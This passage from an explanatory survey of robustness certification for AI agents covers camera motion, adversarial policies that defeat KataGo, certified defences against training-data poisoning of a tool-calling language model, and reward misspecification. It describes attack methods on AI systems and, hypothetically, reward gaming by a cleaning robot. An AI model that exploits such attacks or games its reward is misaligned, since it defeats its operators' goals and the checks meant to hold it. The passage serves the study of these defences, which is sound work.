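Agents add a difficulty because they move. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide from 20 metres away is 128 pixels wide from 5 metres. At that size it touches 146 of the 224 strips, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the label. A car therefore loses its certificate as it approaches a defaced road sign.

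### Camera motion

Pixel distances are a poor measure of slight camera movements. If a movement shifts a vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel in an image with 1,080 rows, 1,080 pixels change completely, and the change has an ℓ2 length of about 33.

Smoothing can avoid this problem by adding the noise to the camera's position instead of the pixels. The certifier generates views of the scene from many random positions near the real one and takes the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and 1,000 views all get the same label, the usual theorem certifies that label for shifts of up to 2.46 centimetres. The certifier needs a model of the scene to generate the views.

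A radius of this size covers vibration or a badly mounted camera, but not a vehicle's motion. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 33 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second. To cover that distance with 1,000 views, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 13 centimetres, and the classifier would have to give the same answer from every sampled position.

The theorem also requires that two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind. Shifting a picture meets this requirement, but pixelating it does not, because pixelating it twice is not the same as pixelating it once by a different amount. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes that don't combine in this way, but reports lower certified accuracy for them than for simpler changes.

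Bound propagation can handle camera motion if there is a formula for how each pixel depends on the camera's position and direction. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives one for scenes that are mostly flat, such as road markings, traffic signs and runways. It then computes linear bounds on every pixel, which a network verifier can use as its input region. A test on a runway classifier revealed weaknesses to camera motion. The paper describes robustness to such motion as an open problem in general.

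*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds noise that follows the natural variation of the images. On a task that labels each pixel of a face as hair, eyes, skin and so on, it certified the correct label for 84% of pixels at σ = 0.5, while ordinary smoothing certified 27%. The two figures cover different disturbances, so they are not directly comparable.

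These certificates mostly concern what a network recognises. A robot that steers by camera should change its action when its viewpoint changes, so a certificate should not require the action to stay the same. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers the range of actions a policy can take when its view shifts. Someone still has to show that every action in that range is safe.

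### Opponents that follow the rules

An attacker who shares an environment with the agent may not need to tamper with anything. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that win by behaving oddly. In one game, a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, in which agents train against copies of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights, and trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

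The new blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the games with a runner that could not see its opponent, because they had fixed that part of its observation at a typical starting value:

| Blocker's win rate | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see it |
|---|---|---|
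| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The adversarial blocker wins only through what the runner sees. In training, it learned particular positions that disrupt this runner. An unusual sight alone is not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the games.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. Unlike the first, this adversary made contact with the runner, tripping it by lying on the ground.

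### The Go programs

These runners were not especially capable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a much stronger agent would resist attack. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the weights.

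The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the program with that rule. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of games.

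The adversary loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks, but further training brought its win rate back up to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the program to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. New adversaries beat all of them:

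| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Win rate of the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five adversaries used some form of the ring. Another adversary exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 version by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions searched per move.

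The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. A separate adversary trained against the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them.

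Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers into a conventional Go network so that it could take in the whole board. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the mixed network 24% of the time and a conventional one 70% of the time. In the other tests, training a new adversary broke the defence, but they did not try this against the mixed network.

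### Why certificates about observations don't apply

An action certificate covers false observations. In these games every observation is true, so the disturbance is zero at every step. KataGo could therefore have a correct certificate with a large radius at every position and still lose the game.

A radius large enough to reach from familiar positions to the adversary's strange ones could keep a player from responding to what its opponent does. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, and Tseng and colleagues remark that it is "not immediately obvious" what robustness should mean there. The runner that can't see its opponent has, in effect, an unlimited radius for the opponent's position. It beats the adversary 99% of the time, but it loses to ordinary blockers far more often than before.

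A certificate against opponents would have to treat their legal moves as the disturbance, just as the water-tank shield treats the flow of water. It would limit how badly any opponent can beat the agent, whereas a successful adversary shows only that the agent can do at least that badly. A program can compute this limit for a small game by working backwards from the end, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, which is too many for this method.

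No car can avoid every collision if other drivers may do anything physically possible, because one of them can ram it. So a useful proof has to assume limits on how others drive, and a hostile driver can break those limits.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter training examples can do damage before the agent runs. The main certificate against this comes from dividing the training data into separate groups, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. An altered example belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

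If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, changing k examples cannot change the result as long as V₁ − V₂ is at least 2k + 1. The factor of 2 appears because a corrupted model can switch its vote from the leader to the runner-up. With 400 votes against 60, for example, the answer is safe against 169 altered examples. Even if an attacker has already poisoned the data, the vote gives the same answer as it would with clean data, as long as the number of altered examples is within the limit.

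Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify an agent that chooses among 150 tools against changes to its training data. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each group. The 500 copies then vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. With 500 votes, the largest possible guarantee is about 250 examples.

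The printed formula for this figure appears to contain an error. It returns the total number of votes the attacker's tool ends up with, including those it had at the start. With 300 votes for the leading tool and 200 for the attacker's, it gives 250, although 51 altered examples would be enough. The error hardly affects the median of 249, because a value so close to the maximum requires nearly all the models to agree. A version that uses less compute, fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, has a reported median of 163. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the true median for that version could be much lower.

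The full version chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per decision instead of 0.3, though an operator with enough processors could run them all at once.

For free text the guarantee is much weaker, because one changed token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate groups of human preference data. For one model family, they could certify with the basic vote that, on average, the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same if one training example was altered. With nine altered examples, the average fell to half a token. The vote did better against an actual attack that altered 10% of the data, keeping the attack's success rate below 6% in every test, compared with up to 49% against single models.

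The certificate covers only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 models start from the same base model, so poison in the base model's training data could corrupt every vote. It also does not cover injected text, which can mislead every model in the same way when the agent runs.

COPA (2022) applies partitioning and voting to reinforcement learning from recorded episodes by training separate policies on separate groups of episodes and letting them vote on each action. A poisoned policy votes at every step, so an attacker who alters a few episodes in advance can influence the agent throughout its task. In a deterministic environment, the agent's path stays the same if the winning action leads by enough votes at every state along it, for the same reason as with false observations.

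### Stable but wrong

A system can become easier to certify by getting worse, like the classifier that labels everything "cat". In the face-labelling experiment, when the noise for ordinary smoothing rose to σ = 1.0, the system abstained on fewer pixels than at lower noise, although its labels had become almost entirely wrong. The network had collapsed to giving similar answers whatever the input. The 500 voting models can also agree on the wrong tool, and the certificate then applies to that wrong choice.

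For photographs, researchers can check the certified label against the true one, but there is seldom a known correct action to check an agent's choice against. Suppose a delivery robot trained in buildings where the reception desk always stood next to the lift, and it learned to go to the lift. In a building with the desk elsewhere, it delivers parcels to the lift because it learned the wrong goal, even though nobody has interfered with anything. It could still have a certificate at every step, since no small change to the camera image alters its route.

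A guaranteed minimum reward does not ensure good behavior if the reward is wrong. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dirt it collects could empty its bin onto the floor and collect the dirt again. Its total reward would be high, and policy smoothing could certify that it stays high under attack.

Proofs about outcomes are more useful here, since a gate that blocks payments above £100 also blocks them for an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Likewise, a vehicle won't collide in a region where its controller has been verified to avoid collisions, whatever its training rewarded. But these proofs exclude only the harms that someone thought to specify, so they don't rule out the behaviour of the delivery robot at the lift, which breaks no safety rule.

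### What a partial guarantee saves

Excluding one class of failure still leaves less to test, and how much less depends first on whether the failures come from chance or from an opponent. If 60 of a machine's 100 failures a year come from sensor errors, a proof that covers those errors prevents 60 failures. But an attacker who had been exploiting the sensors can switch to another method, so the number of successful attacks may hardly change. For example, the Go defences, though not certificates, stopped the old adversaries, but the researchers then trained new ones. The guarantee still helps if the remaining attacks are harder to carry out or more likely to be detected.

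The number of inputs also limits what testers can certify. Suppose they can certify the cart's action for errors of up to 0.05 in position and velocity, each ranging from −2 to 2. Then 1,600 tests on a grid cover every possible state, because each test result holds for the whole square around it. Near the line where the right action changes from left to right, the certificate fails and testers have to look more closely. No such grid is possible for an Atari screen. Even with two brightness ranges per pixel, 7,056 pixels would need about 10²¹²⁴ tests.

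Separate proofs of robustness to two disturbances also don't guarantee robustness to both at once, as Delattre and colleagues showed for drifting scores and wrong labels. A controller with one proof for wind and another for sensor error therefore still needs a joint proof, or tests with both present.

Certificates reduce the need for testing most reliably where physics or software enforces the limit. If every payment passes through a gate with a £100 cap, testers don't need to try larger payments, whoever the attacker is.
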